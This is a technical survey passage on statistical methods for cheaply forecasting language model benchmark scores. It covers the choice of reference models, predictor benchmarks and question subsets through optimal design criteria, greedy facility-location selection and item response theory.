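Over this range, all three criteria rate −1 and 3 the same as −3 and 1, although the first pair has half the variance at 5. D-optimality also ties the last two pairs, because it doesn't depend on where the forecasts will be. I-optimality separates them when the range matches the forecasts. Over a range from 3 to 5, the average variance is 8.67 for the inner pair and 2.67 for the strongest pair.

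A-optimality's ranking of reference models can depend on where the capability scale has its zero, because it includes the variance of the regression's constant, which is the forecast for a model with capability 0. If the forecaster moves the zero to the new model's capability, A becomes 13.5 for the inner pair and 5.5 for the strongest, which reverses their order. Changing the units can also change the ranking. Both the zero and the units are conventions, so A-optimality is hard to justify for this purpose.

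### Paying by the size of the model

If the cost of running a model is proportional to its number of parameters, running the 12-model list of Ruan and colleagues costs as much as running one model with about 437 billion parameters. Falcon 180B accounts for 41% of that cost. Their other 12-model list, which has no model above 7B, totals about 57 billion parameters and costs 13% as much. Cost is only loosely related to capability. Llama 3 70B costs less than half as much as Falcon 180B and scores higher on MMLU, so a newer model can often cover the strong end of the capability range for less.

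A common method for unequal costs is to add models one at a time, choosing whichever lowers the forecast's variance most per unit of cost. Suppose the forecaster has run models at capabilities −1 and 1 and wants to forecast a model at 5. Adding a model at 3 would lower the variance from 13 to 2.33, while adding one at −3 would lower it to 4.83. The method therefore favors the weaker model once the stronger one costs about 1.31 times as much. Choosing the weaker model makes sense if the savings pay for further runs, but if the budget covers only one more run and either model is affordable, it gives a worse forecast.

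### Evaluating a fifth of the models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) applies this kind of selection to thousands of open models to estimate the benchmark score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after the model has had the usual further training. The paper's capability boundary is the score that 98% of such models with that much compute do not exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, this boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH.

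The boundary is the 98th percentile, because a single odd result can determine the maximum. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), while the next best model with the same base got 36%. The boundary follows a sigmoid,

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + bz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the scores.

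The balanced I-optimal design chooses which models to evaluate. It needs a rough curve to start from, so it begins with the models that have the least and the most compute, plus up to two near the steepest part of the curve. For every other candidate, it calculates how far the curve at that model's compute would move if each of the four parameters changed slightly. These four numbers take the place of the row sᵢ in the straight-line formula. The design then divides the compute range into B bins and looks for the set of models that maximises

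−(1/B) Σ v_b + λ Σ log(n_b + ε)

Here v_b is the approximate variance of the curve at the middle of bin b, n_b is the number of chosen models in that bin, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite for empty bins. The first part is I-optimality over a finite list of points, which could equally be called V-optimality. The second part favors spending in every bin, even though small models are cheaper, because a second model in a bin adds about 0.69 to the sum of logarithms and an eleventh adds less than 0.1. The procedure adds models one at a time in order of gain per parameter until the budget runs out.

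Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries on one period of releases and tested them on the next. They found that errors fall quickly as the budget grows and level off between 20% and 50% of the cost of evaluating everything. They conclude that about 20% of that cost is enough to closely recover the boundaries of the full fit, and that 5% is enough for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MUSR (reasoning over long stories). They plot these errors but set no threshold for what counts as close.

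*A balanced I-optimal sampling design recovers near-full-data capability frontiers* quantifies them by reanalyzing the released data. The paper is unsigned, undated and not peer reviewed. The table gives the average vertical distance, in percentage points, between the reduced and full boundaries.

| Benchmark | 5% of budget | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 8.1 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
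| BBH | 5.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| MUSR | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| average | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| average, random models at the same cost | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

An average distance of 2.2 points at 20% is fairly close, although the boundary for MATH is still off by 4.4. The claim about GPQA and MUSR at 5% also holds up, but GPQA is an easy case. Guessing among its four options gets 25%, and the full boundary only reaches 42% at 10²⁴ operations, so almost any sensible curve would be within a few points.

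The results look worse on the next period's models. If a boundary is right, 98% of these models should fall on or below it. The actual share within each bin differed from 98% by an average of 2.9 points with the whole budget, 5.2 points with 20% of it, and 11.0 points with 5%. On BBH, the difference grew from 1.6 points with the whole budget to 6.2 with 20%.

At every budget from 5% to 50%, randomly chosen models came closer to the full boundary than the design did. The reanalysis used only three random draws for each combination of benchmark, period and budget, so it does not show that random selection is better, but it also shows no advantage for the design.

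One likely reason is the number of models. The data contain around 900 usable models per period, so 5% of the budget covers about 45 of average size. That many random models will usually cover a single axis well, but with 12 models and three capability scores, an unlucky draw does much more harm. The variance formula also suits a boundary poorly. It treats every evaluated model as an equally good measurement of the curve, but the curve depends mostly on the few best models at each level of compute. In late 2024, the leaderboard gained 156 models built on Llama 3 8B. They share the same compute and almost the same cost, so the design has no basis for choosing among them, and a random 8 would include none of the top three 85% of the time.

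The study deals with unequal costs but does not test forecasts for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only where their compute ranges overlap, and their design weights every bin equally. A forecaster interested in larger models could give more weight to the top bins or add a point beyond them, but neither would help if the boundary moves. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the boundary on MATH for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. This problem affects capability scores less than compute, since a better training recipe also raises a model's scores on the predictor benchmarks.

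### Choosing training runs one at a time

The next two methods are for choosing which models to train, and for how long, rather than which finished models to evaluate. Researchers use both to fit scaling laws, formulas that forecast a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from settings such as its size and the amount of training data. A training run usually costs far more than an evaluation, so researchers have more reason to choose each run carefully.

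*Spend Less, Fit Better* is designed for a target region of configurations that are too expensive to explore freely. If the scaling law has p parameters, the method first trains the 2.5p cheapest candidates. It fits the law to them from 64 different starting points, because a complicated law can fit the same cheap runs in several ways and give different forecasts for the expensive ones. It then groups fits that give similar forecasts in the target region.

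The method then estimates how much training each remaining candidate would reduce uncertainty in the target region, counting both the variance within each group of fits and the disagreement between groups. It divides this expected reduction by the candidate's cost to the power 0.4, so a run that costs 100 times as much needs about 6.3 times the reduction to score equally. The method trains the highest-scoring candidate, refits the law, and repeats the calculation until the budget is spent.

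The test covered 65 laws in eight tasks, including choices of vocabulary size, learning rate and data mixture. The five baselines were random choice, the cheapest run first, random choice weighted towards cheap runs, D-optimality and V-optimality. The budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the cost of all candidate runs for six of the tasks, and 20%, 35% and 50% for the other two, whose runs vary less in cost. The table gives R squared in the target region, averaged over the eight tasks with equal weight.

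| Selection | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| random, weighted towards cheap | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| D-optimality | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimality | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| the new method | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Fitting the laws to every candidate run gives 0.71, less than either of the last two methods achieves with the largest budget. That supports the claimed saving of about 90% on most tasks. But the new method is only slightly better than V-optimality, and the larger gain comes from choosing runs to suit the target region, as V-optimality does but D-optimality does not. The two classical rules also chose one run at a time and refitted the law after each, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by choosing every run in advance.

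A tenth of the data can beat all of it. *Spend Less, Fit Better* attributes this to the fact that none of the laws is exactly right, so cheap runs can pull the curve away from the expensive ones. For the laws on learning rate and batch size, the cheaper half of the runs gave an R squared of −0.79 and the more expensive half gave 0.12, with the same number of runs in each.

The same thing can happen with finished models. In the four-model example, suppose the true scores curve slightly upwards, by 1 point times the square of capability. The models at −3 and 3 then lie 9 points above the straight line, and the new model lies 25 points above it. A line through the outer pair gives a forecast 16 points too low, a line through the two strongest models 8 points too low, and a line through all four 20 points too low. With 5 points of noise, the typical error of the fitted line is 17.4 points for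 the outer pair, 13.7 for the strongest pair and 20.9 for all four. The strongest pair is now the best of the three, although it looked poor under the assumption of a straight line. A forecaster who is unsure of the curve's shape should therefore include more strong models than the variance formula suggests.

### Stopping runs early

In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) start training every candidate model but finish only a few. They use successive halving, which gives each model the same small amount of compute, drops those with the highest loss and divides the next share of the budget among the rest. Small models improve faster at first and level off sooner, so successive halving can drop large models too early. They therefore also tried ranking models by future loss, as predicted by a statistical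 model fitted to all the learning curves so far.

They trained 90 small GPT-style models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and applied the method to random pools of 5, 10 and 20 of them. It used 75.6% to 98.7% less compute than training every model in the pool to the end, and the resulting scaling laws were close to those from full training. Predicting the learning curves helped find a model with lower loss, by up to 2.84% on average. Halving without predictions came closer to the law from full training at the smaller budget, while halving with predictions came closer at the larger one. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between repeats.

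The savings look large partly because they are measured against training every model to the end, the alternative that uses the most compute. Dividing the same reduced budget evenly among the models would save just as much, but the lowest loss it reached was 0.7% to 11.5% higher than with halving.

Successive halving does not work well for choosing reference models. A finished model has no learning curve left to monitor, and dropping the weakest candidates would remove the low end of the range. Schram and colleagues avoid this loss because they keep the partial curves of stopped runs in their data.

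### When to choose in rounds

For finished models, a list fixed in advance is usually enough if the forecaster knows roughly how hard the target benchmark is. All the runs can happen at the same time, and the new model's position can go straight into the formula. Refitting after every run would add delay, and nobody has measured its advantage in this setting.

Choosing models in rounds is worthwhile when the target's difficulty is unknown and each run is expensive, as with a new benchmark of long agent tasks. Two rounds will probably capture most of the benefit. The first could use three or four cheap models spread over the capability range, so that the forecaster loses little money if they all score zero. For the second, the forecaster can choose all the remaining models at once, based on the fitted curve, the new model's capability and each candidate's cost.

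More rounds soon bring little improvement, because they don't reduce the new model's own noise. If that noise has a standard deviation σ of 5 points and the fit variance at the target is σ²/2, the typical forecast error is 6.1 points. Halving the fit variance again would lower the error only to 5.6 points.

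## Criteria for choosing predictor benchmarks

The other choice is which predictor benchmarks to run on each new model. In Smola's version of the problem, evaluators run a new model on k of N benchmarks, and a formula forecasts its scores on the other N − k, so every benchmark left out is a target.

The formula uses standardised scores, where 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. Let A be the set of selected benchmarks, U the set of unselected ones, and C the table of correlations between benchmarks, estimated from earlier models. The forecasts are

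ẑ_U = C_UA C_AA⁻¹ z_A

Here z_A holds the new model's standardized scores on the selected benchmarks, C_UA holds the correlations between the unselected and selected benchmarks, and C_AA holds the correlations among the selected ones. If only one benchmark is selected, the forecast is the correlation times the score. For example, if a model scores one standard deviation above average on the selected benchmark, its forecast on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.9 is 0.9 standard deviations above average. If several benchmarks are selected, C_AA⁻¹ keeps the formula from double-counting the information they share.

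This is a linear Gaussian predictor, which gives the expected scores if all scores follow a joint normal distribution. Although real scores do not (statistical tests rejected normality for all 57 MMLU subjects), no other linear formula has a lower expected squared error under any distribution, given the right correlations. Unlike the full fit with capability scores and a sigmoid, the predictor needs only averages, standard deviations and correlations, which Smola can estimate from an incomplete score matrix. He also tried two more flexible methods for filling in missing scores on four matrices, and neither predicted significantly better on any of them.

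### Four objectives

An objective assigns a number to each possible selection, and the forecaster looks for the selection with the highest number.

**Explained variance** adds up how well the selection predicts each benchmark:

F_EV(A) = Σⱼ R²(j | A), where R²(j | A) = C_jA C_AA⁻¹ C_Aj

R²(j | A) is the share of benchmark j's variance that a regression on the selected benchmarks explains. It equals 1 if j is selected. If the correlations are exact, the R² over the unselected benchmarks is (F_EV − k)/(N − k), so for a given k, the selection with the highest explained variance has the lowest expected squared error.

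**Facility location** considers only the best single predictor of each benchmark:

F_FL(A) = Σⱼ max over i in A of max(C_ij, 0)

The facility location objective adds up each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark, counting negative correlations as zero. It is named after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applied the objective to score correlations, and Smola adopted that version.

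**Entropy** measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly. For normal scores and a fixed k, maximising it amounts to maximising

F_H(A) = log det C_AA

The determinant is large when the selected benchmarks have little in common.

**Mutual information** measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones:

F_MI(A) = ½ log(det C_AA · det C_UU / det C)

Explained variance and facility location are coverage objectives because both measure how well the selected benchmarks predict every benchmark. Entropy and mutual information come from sensor placement, such as deciding which rooms of a building should get a thermometer.

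The information objectives depend on the determinant of the forecast errors' covariance matrix, while total squared error is the sum of the error variances. Suppose one unselected benchmark has 0.8 of its variance left unexplained and another has 0.02. Halving either figure lowers the logarithm of their product by the same amount, but halving the first lowers total squared error by 0.4, while halving the second lowers it by 0.01.

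### Greedy selection and its guarantee

There are about 4.2 million ways to choose 5 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Greedy selection avoids checking most of them by starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the benchmark that raises the objective most. Choosing five subjects this way takes only 275 evaluations of the objective.

The method works well if adding a benchmark never lowers the objective and the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that a benchmark adds less to a larger selection than to a smaller one contained in it. Facility location has both properties. A new proxy helps only the benchmarks it predicts better than their current best proxy does, and there are fewer of these as the selection grows.

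Under these conditions, the greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. At any step, adding all k benchmarks from the best selection would close the gap between its value and the greedy selection's value. By diminishing returns, at least one of those benchmarks would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy step does no worse. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is always below 1/e.

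Explained variance lacks diminishing returns, because a benchmark can add more when others have already been selected. Suppose one benchmark tests reading, another has word problems that depend equally on reading and arithmetic, and three more test mostly arithmetic, with arithmetic ability accounting for 90% of the variance in each. If the reading test is selected first, it explains all of its own variance and half that of the word problems, a gain of 1.5. If the word problems are already selected, adding the reading test lets the regression subtract the reading part from them and forecast the arithmetic tests much better, a gain of 1.85. The guarantee for explained variance is therefore weaker and depends on the data. For two benchmarks, the guarantee averaged 51% to 60% of the optimum on Smola's four main matrices.

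Greedy selection does much better than this in practice. Smola compared it with the best possible set of three and found that, on each of these matrices, it reached on average at least 97.7% of the optimal explained variance and 98.8% of the optimal facility-location value.

These percentages apply to the objective and do not bound the forecast error. The objective assumes that every selected benchmark is predicted perfectly and that the estimated correlations are correct. A selection that is optimal for this objective can still forecast badly if the correlations are wrong.

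### An example with seven benchmarks

Suppose three benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.9, another three correlate with each other at 0.8, and the correlation between the two groups is 0.5. A seventh benchmark correlates with none of the others. The budget covers two runs.

The first pick is a benchmark from the first group under both coverage objectives, explained variance and mutual information. Its explained variance is 1 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.37, against 3.03 for a benchmark from the second group and 1 for the isolated benchmark. Under entropy, all seven tie because a single standardised score always has a variance of 1. Smola breaks such ties by explained variance. The next table shows what each possible second pick would add.

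| Second pick | Explained variance | Facility location | Entropy | Mutual information | R squared on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| another from the first group | 0.27 | 0.10 | −1.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| one from the second group | 1.56 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| the isolated benchmark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

Both coverage objectives favour a benchmark from the second group, because running it also helps to forecast the other two in that group. Entropy is highest with the isolated benchmark, which the first pick predicts worst. Running the isolated benchmark does not help to forecast the others, so R squared is 0.47, compared with 0.59 for a pick from the second group.

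Mutual information also selects a benchmark from the second group here, but its third choice is poor. The isolated benchmark adds nothing to mutual information, while a second member of the second group adds 0.001, so the criterion selects this near-duplicate and ends with an R squared of 0.59. The coverage objectives add the isolated benchmark instead and reach 0.73. Entropy also reaches 0.73, because by then it has selected the same three benchmarks in a different order.

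The rise from 0.59 to 0.73 is rather misleading, because no forecast has improved. The isolated benchmark was impossible to predict, and running the model on it removes it from the set of benchmarks to be forecast. R squared values for different k are therefore calculated on different sets of benchmarks.

Facility location's choice was also close, at 1.10 against 1.00. If the second group correlated at 0.7 instead of 0.8, facility location would add the isolated benchmark, while explained variance would still add one from the second group, which is the better choice. Squaring the correlations would make facility location add one from the second group too, though squaring made almost no difference on Smola's data.

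### The comparison on eleven score matrices

Smola tested the objectives on 11 score matrices built from public results. For each matrix, he randomly divided the models into ten groups, and he repeated this five times. He held out each group in turn and used the other nine to compute the correlations and select benchmarks, which gave 50 splits per matrix. He used the same splits for every rule so that he could compare the rules on each split.

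The table gives the average R squared on the held-out models for the MMLU subjects and for MTEB, the collection of text-embedding tasks.

| Matrix | Benchmarks run | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.832 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| MMLU | 5 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
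| MTEB | 1 | 0.659 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.502 |
| MTEB | 5 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| MTEB | 10 | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.784 |

A good criterion helps most when a forecaster can run only one or two benchmarks. On MMLU, the lead of facility location over random choice is only about 0.03 with ten subjects. If scores on a subject have a standard deviation of 15 points, the MMLU results correspond to typical errors of 5.6 points with facility location and 7.5 with random choice for one subject, and 4.3 and 5.0 points for five. On MTEB, the lead falls from 0.16 with one task to 0.02 with five and is 0.04 with ten, and neither of these smaller leads is statistically significant.

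Smola counted significant differences over 32 settings. Each setting pairs one of the 11 matrices with a selection of 3, 5 or 10 benchmarks, and he left out one pairing because the matrix was too small. He also included two simple rules. The first selects the benchmarks with the highest average correlation with the others, and the second selects those that best represent the first k principal components.

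| Facility location compared with | Significantly better | No significant difference | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| explained variance | 0 | 26 | 6 |
| mutual information | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| entropy | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| highest average correlation | 22 | 10 | 0 |
| principal components | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| random choice | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Facility location lost to explained variance six times, each time by 0.005 or less. The win and loss counts overstate the evidence, since several matrices share benchmarks or models, and Smola did not correct for testing many settings. Still, facility location never lost significantly to anything except the other coverage objective, and it stayed at or near the top on most tests with models released later.

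Choosing the benchmarks with the highest average correlation performs worst because near-duplicates all get high averages. With ten MMLU subjects, this method reached 0.886, compared with 0.911 for random choice.

On MMLU, facility location chose the same five subjects in all 50 splits. Professional psychology is the best proxy for 27 of the unselected subjects, a miscellaneous category for 21, and elementary mathematics for 4. The other two, college mathematics and abstract algebra, are not the best proxy for any unselected subject. They were chosen because the earlier picks predicted them worst, so facility location was by then working much like the entropy criterion.

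### Why the information objectives do worse

An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information for small selections because it outperformed entropy, but the latest version withdraws this advice. Candidates tie exactly at the first step of entropy selection, and rounding errors broke the tie in the earlier experiments. When explained variance breaks ties instead, entropy is better than mutual information for selecting a single MMLU subject, and neither is consistently better for larger selections.

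The same tie probably explains part of facility location's large advantage in the tests by Yao and colleagues. With one MMLU subject, they reported an R squared of about 0.61 for entropy and 0.86 for facility location, and noted that entropy's first pick can be arbitrarily bad. In Smola's latest results, both methods have an R squared of 0.860 with one subject. Facility location still predicts better for larger selections, where the gap on MMLU is about 0.01.

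Mutual information has a different flaw. It first selects the benchmark that all the others together predict best, even if that benchmark predicts the others poorly. On the matrix that pools nine leaderboards, it first selected the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, in 48 of the 50 splits. The other benchmarks together explain 95% of that score's variance according to the estimated correlations, but the score alone predicts them with an R squared of only 0.170. MMLU's astronomy subject, which the explained-variance criterion usually selects first, predicts the others with an R squared of 0.533.

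Smola also checked the objectives without greedy selection. He drew random sets of five MMLU subjects and ranked the sets by each objective and by R squared on held-out models. The rank correlation with R squared was 0.97 for explained variance, 0.81 for facility location, 0.56 for entropy and 0.29 for mutual information. MMLU has no missing scores and over 5,000 models, so noisy correlations can't be the main reason the objectives differ.

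A weakness of facility location is that many weak correlations can outweigh a few strong ones. On the pooled matrix, its first pick had an R squared of 0.317, compared with 0.490 for the first pick of explained variance, but the gap varied so much between splits that it was not statistically significant. Smola recommends facility location because it has a guarantee and because anyone can check which benchmark stands in for which. On a dense matrix with many models, explained variance is just as defensible.

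### When benchmarks differ in cost

When some benchmarks cost far more to run than others, it makes more sense to limit their total cost than their number. MMLU's subjects, for example, have between 100 and 1,534 questions each. As with reference models, the greedy method can then repeatedly add the benchmark with the highest gain per unit of cost that fits the remaining budget.

On its own, this rule can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 100, one benchmark costs 1 and adds 1 to the objective, and another costs 100 and adds 4.3. The rule buys the first because it has the better ratio, which leaves too little money for the second. Comparing the greedy selection with the best single benchmark within the budget, and keeping whichever has the higher value, limits this loss. For facility location, the result is at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the best affordable value.

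Smola tested this with a budget of 1% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or about 140, which is enough for one small subject. Facility location with costs reached an R squared of 0.836, compared with 0.707 for random choice. Facility location without costs reached only 0.373. It considers subjects in its usual order and skips any that exceed the budget, such as professional psychology and the miscellaneous category, which have several hundred questions each. It probably ended up with abstract algebra or college mathematics, which have 100 each. These two subjects are useful additions to a longer list but poor choices on their own.

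Choosing the subjects with the fewest questions first also worked well, because many small subjects together cover MMLU well. It was slightly better than facility location with costs at three of the seven budgets, by up to 0.006, and worse at the other four. But running a benchmark also involves fixed work, such as setting up the software and checking the output. When Smola counted this work as an extra 173 questions per subject, choosing the smallest subjects first was worse at all but one of the feasible budgets.

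On MTEB, taking costs into account made no significant difference, even though the largest task has nearly 90,000 times as many samples as the smallest.

The number of questions in a benchmark can also be a poor measure of its cost. Smola compared the number of questions with the number of tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) in three HELM suites. The rank correlation was 0.83 for HELM's version of MMLU but only 0.14 for HELM Lite, which mixes different kinds of tasks. For agent benchmarks, forecasters should use what earlier runs actually cost.

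### Promised and reached R squared

The predicted R squared for a selection of benchmarks is (F_EV − k)/(N − k), calculated from the estimated correlations. For five benchmarks chosen by explained variance, Smola measured how far the R squared on held-out models fell below this prediction, and how much of the shortfall came from held-out models that lacked scores on some of the selected benchmarks.

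| Score matrix | Promised minus reached | Part due to missing scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| MTEB | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| nine pooled leaderboards | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| BenchPress | 0.842 | 0.185 |

The missing scores are a limitation of the test, because a forecaster who runs all five benchmarks on a new model will have all five scores. The promise for the pooled leaderboards is therefore better than the total suggests. On BenchPress, most of the gap has other causes, mainly errors in the estimated correlations.

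Selection makes these errors worse because it favours benchmarks whose correlations are overestimated by chance. Suppose 48 candidates have no real correlation with some benchmark. If each correlation is estimated from ten models, the highest of the 48 will typically be around 0.7, and the forecaster will expect that candidate to explain about half the variance. With 1,000 models, the highest will be only about 0.07. Selecting by explained variance is particularly prone to this problem, since it also maximises the R squared that the forecaster expects.

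More models in the score matrix reduce these errors. Smola tried choosing five benchmarks by facility location with correlations estimated from only a tenth of the models. On MMLU, where that tenth was still over 500 models, R squared barely changed. On the pooled leaderboards, where it was about 12 models, R squared fell from 0.614 to 0.137, no better than choosing benchmarks at random.

If the R squared on held-out models is far lower than predicted, collecting more scores for existing models will probably help more than changing the objective.

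### Selecting for one costly target

For a forecaster who cares about only one target benchmark t, the natural objective is R²(t | A), with t excluded from the candidates. In the seven-benchmark example, if t belongs to the second group, another member of that group explains 64% of its variance, whereas the benchmark that the coverage objectives pick first explains only 25%. If several targets matter unequally, the forecaster can weight each benchmark in the sum, and facility location keeps its guarantee as long as no weight is negative.

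Smola tested a related case by barring a whole group of benchmarks from selection and then forecasting that group. On MTEB, where the groups were the seven task types, five benchmarks chosen by facility location with no knowledge of the barred group predicted it with an R squared of 0.668, compared with 0.676 for random choice. R squared rose to 0.707 when the objective counted the barred benchmarks among those to be predicted. Facility location therefore covers only the benchmarks in its objective, and an expensive target benchmark should be included there even if no new model will ever be run on it.

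Choosing predictors by their correlation with the target benchmark requires existing scores on the target. If only 12 reference models have scores on it, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to tell good predictors from mediocre ones. For a new target, a selection that covers many established benchmarks is probably safer.

### Clustering, search and text similarity

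Zeng and Papailiopoulos add benchmarks one at a time. At each step, they try every remaining benchmark, fill in the hidden scores with their own predictor and keep the benchmark that gives the lowest forecast error. Smola notes that with his linear predictor this rule becomes greedy explained variance. The rule works with any predictor and any error measure. However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos count the scores on selected benchmarks as forecasts with zero error, so part of the improvement from each added benchmark is automatic. The rule also sometimes chose two versions of the same benchmark, such as two AIME mathematics contests.

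Direct search is less reliable when few models are available. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, looked for small subsets of 313 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, that would best predict the remaining tasks for a new model family. Greedy search was unstable, and its forecasts sometimes got worse when it was allowed more tasks. With 42 tasks, it did worse than taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. The data covered only six model families. To save computing time, the search used one of the 30 ways of holding out two of them, so it could easily overfit to that one split.

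Clustering did at least as well as the best random subset, without searching for subsets with low error. Ye and colleagues grouped similar tasks using the numerical descriptions their predictor had learned, then chose the task nearest the centre of each group. Restricting the choice to tasks that had appeared in successful random subsets gave results that were as good or better. Like facility location, this method favours typical tasks and avoids duplicates.

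*SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) scores a selection of benchmarks by facility location divided by the number of benchmarks, and tries nine measures of similarity. It mostly judges a selection by whether models' win rates on it have a correlation of at least 0.95 with their win rates on the whole suite. One benchmark was enough for HELM and one subject for MMLU, but random choice needed only 2.5 and 2.3 on average. On 74 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, the best similarity measure needed 21 tasks and random choice needed 25.2. Ordinary correlation needed 42, so facility location does not always beat random choice.

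Subramani and colleagues also report a near-zero squared error for forecasts of the remaining scores. Their summary figures for the two best methods are between 0.002 and 0.005, on a scale from 0 (chance level) to 1. If these are average squared errors, the forecasts are typically off by 4 to 7 percentage points, so they are useful, but the error is not negligible.

Task similarity can also be based on model rankings. In *Vygotsky Distance*, Surkov and Yamshchikov (2024) treat two tasks as similar if models rank in a similar order on both. They estimate that one could remove at least 40% of the tasks from most of the language benchmarks they studied. This approach suits a forecaster who wants to know which model is better, but it ignores how far apart the scores are.

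All of these methods need scores from earlier models. Yao and colleagues instead compare the text of the questions, treating two benchmarks as similar if their questions cover much the same topics and formats. They converted each question into numbers with a text-embedding model and applied facility location to the overlaps between 35 benchmarks. MMLU ranked first, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of it, ranked 25th because its text is so similar to MMLU's. Yao and colleagues did not test how well this order predicts scores. Benchmarks with similar text may not produce similar scores, since strong models may all score near the top of MMLU but differ on MMLU-Pro. The method is therefore most useful for spotting likely duplicates before any scores exist.

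## Shortened benchmarks and the errors they add

A forecaster can also keep a benchmark and ask only some of its questions. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, split this into two steps: choosing the questions and estimating a model's full score from its answers. In the simplest method, the forecaster draws questions at random and uses the share of correct answers as the estimate. Most other methods require the reference models' results on every question, but many leaderboards publish only total scores.

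### Random questions

If a model would get a share p of a long benchmark right, its score on n random questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 3 points at 90%. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error.

The sampling error is smaller when the sample makes up much of the benchmark. A random 100 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions give a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 5 for 100 questions from a much larger benchmark.

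Full runs have errors too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can change by 1 to 3 points when the same model gets the same prompts again, and that different evaluation software can shift a score by more than 5 points. A score from 1,000 random questions has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is within the range of variation between repeat runs, so running the rest of a long benchmark adds little precision.

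### Clustering and item response theory

Most later work builds on two methods from 2024. Anchor Points, by Vivek and colleagues, puts questions into the same cluster if the same reference models tend to get them right. It then asks one typical question from each cluster and weights the answer by the cluster's size. Suppose 1,000 questions form clusters of 500, 300 and 200. A model that gets the first and third typical questions right and the second wrong would get an estimated score of 70%. In practice there are dozens of clusters, because three answers give too little information about a model.

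tinyBenchmarks, by Maia Polo and colleagues, uses item response theory, a statistical approach to test design. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability increases from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it, the chance rises from 12% to 88% for a question with a = 2, but only from 38% to 62% for one with a = 0.5. tinyBenchmarks lets ability have several components, so a becomes a list of weights.

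The method first estimates a and b for every question from the reference models' answers. After a new model answers a few questions, the method finds the ability that makes those answers most likely. The formula then gives the model's chance of answering each remaining question correctly, and these chances replace the missing results. A second version averages this estimate with one from clusters of similar questions, weighting each by its likely reliability. The original claim was that 100 questions per benchmark are enough to estimate the full score to within about 2 points.

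metabench (2025), by Kipnis and colleagues, applies the same theory to six benchmarks at once and keeps 3% of their questions. It divides the range of abilities into bins and takes the most informative question for each one, so that the short test works for weak and strong models alike. Bowyer and colleagues found that it needs a large number of reference models and tends to do poorly with the 15 to 50 they used.

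### Choosing questions during the test

A fixed list wastes questions on models for which they are too easy or too hard. Adaptive testing avoids this by choosing each question in the light of the answers so far. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the usual measure of what a question contributes, its Fisher information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

For a given discrimination, a question gives the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with ability 2 has a 98% chance of correctly answering a question with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty 0, so the information is only 0.07. A question with a = 1 and difficulty 2 gives 0.25, over three times as much, despite its lower discrimination. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 100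 of the harder questions or about 350 of the easier ones.

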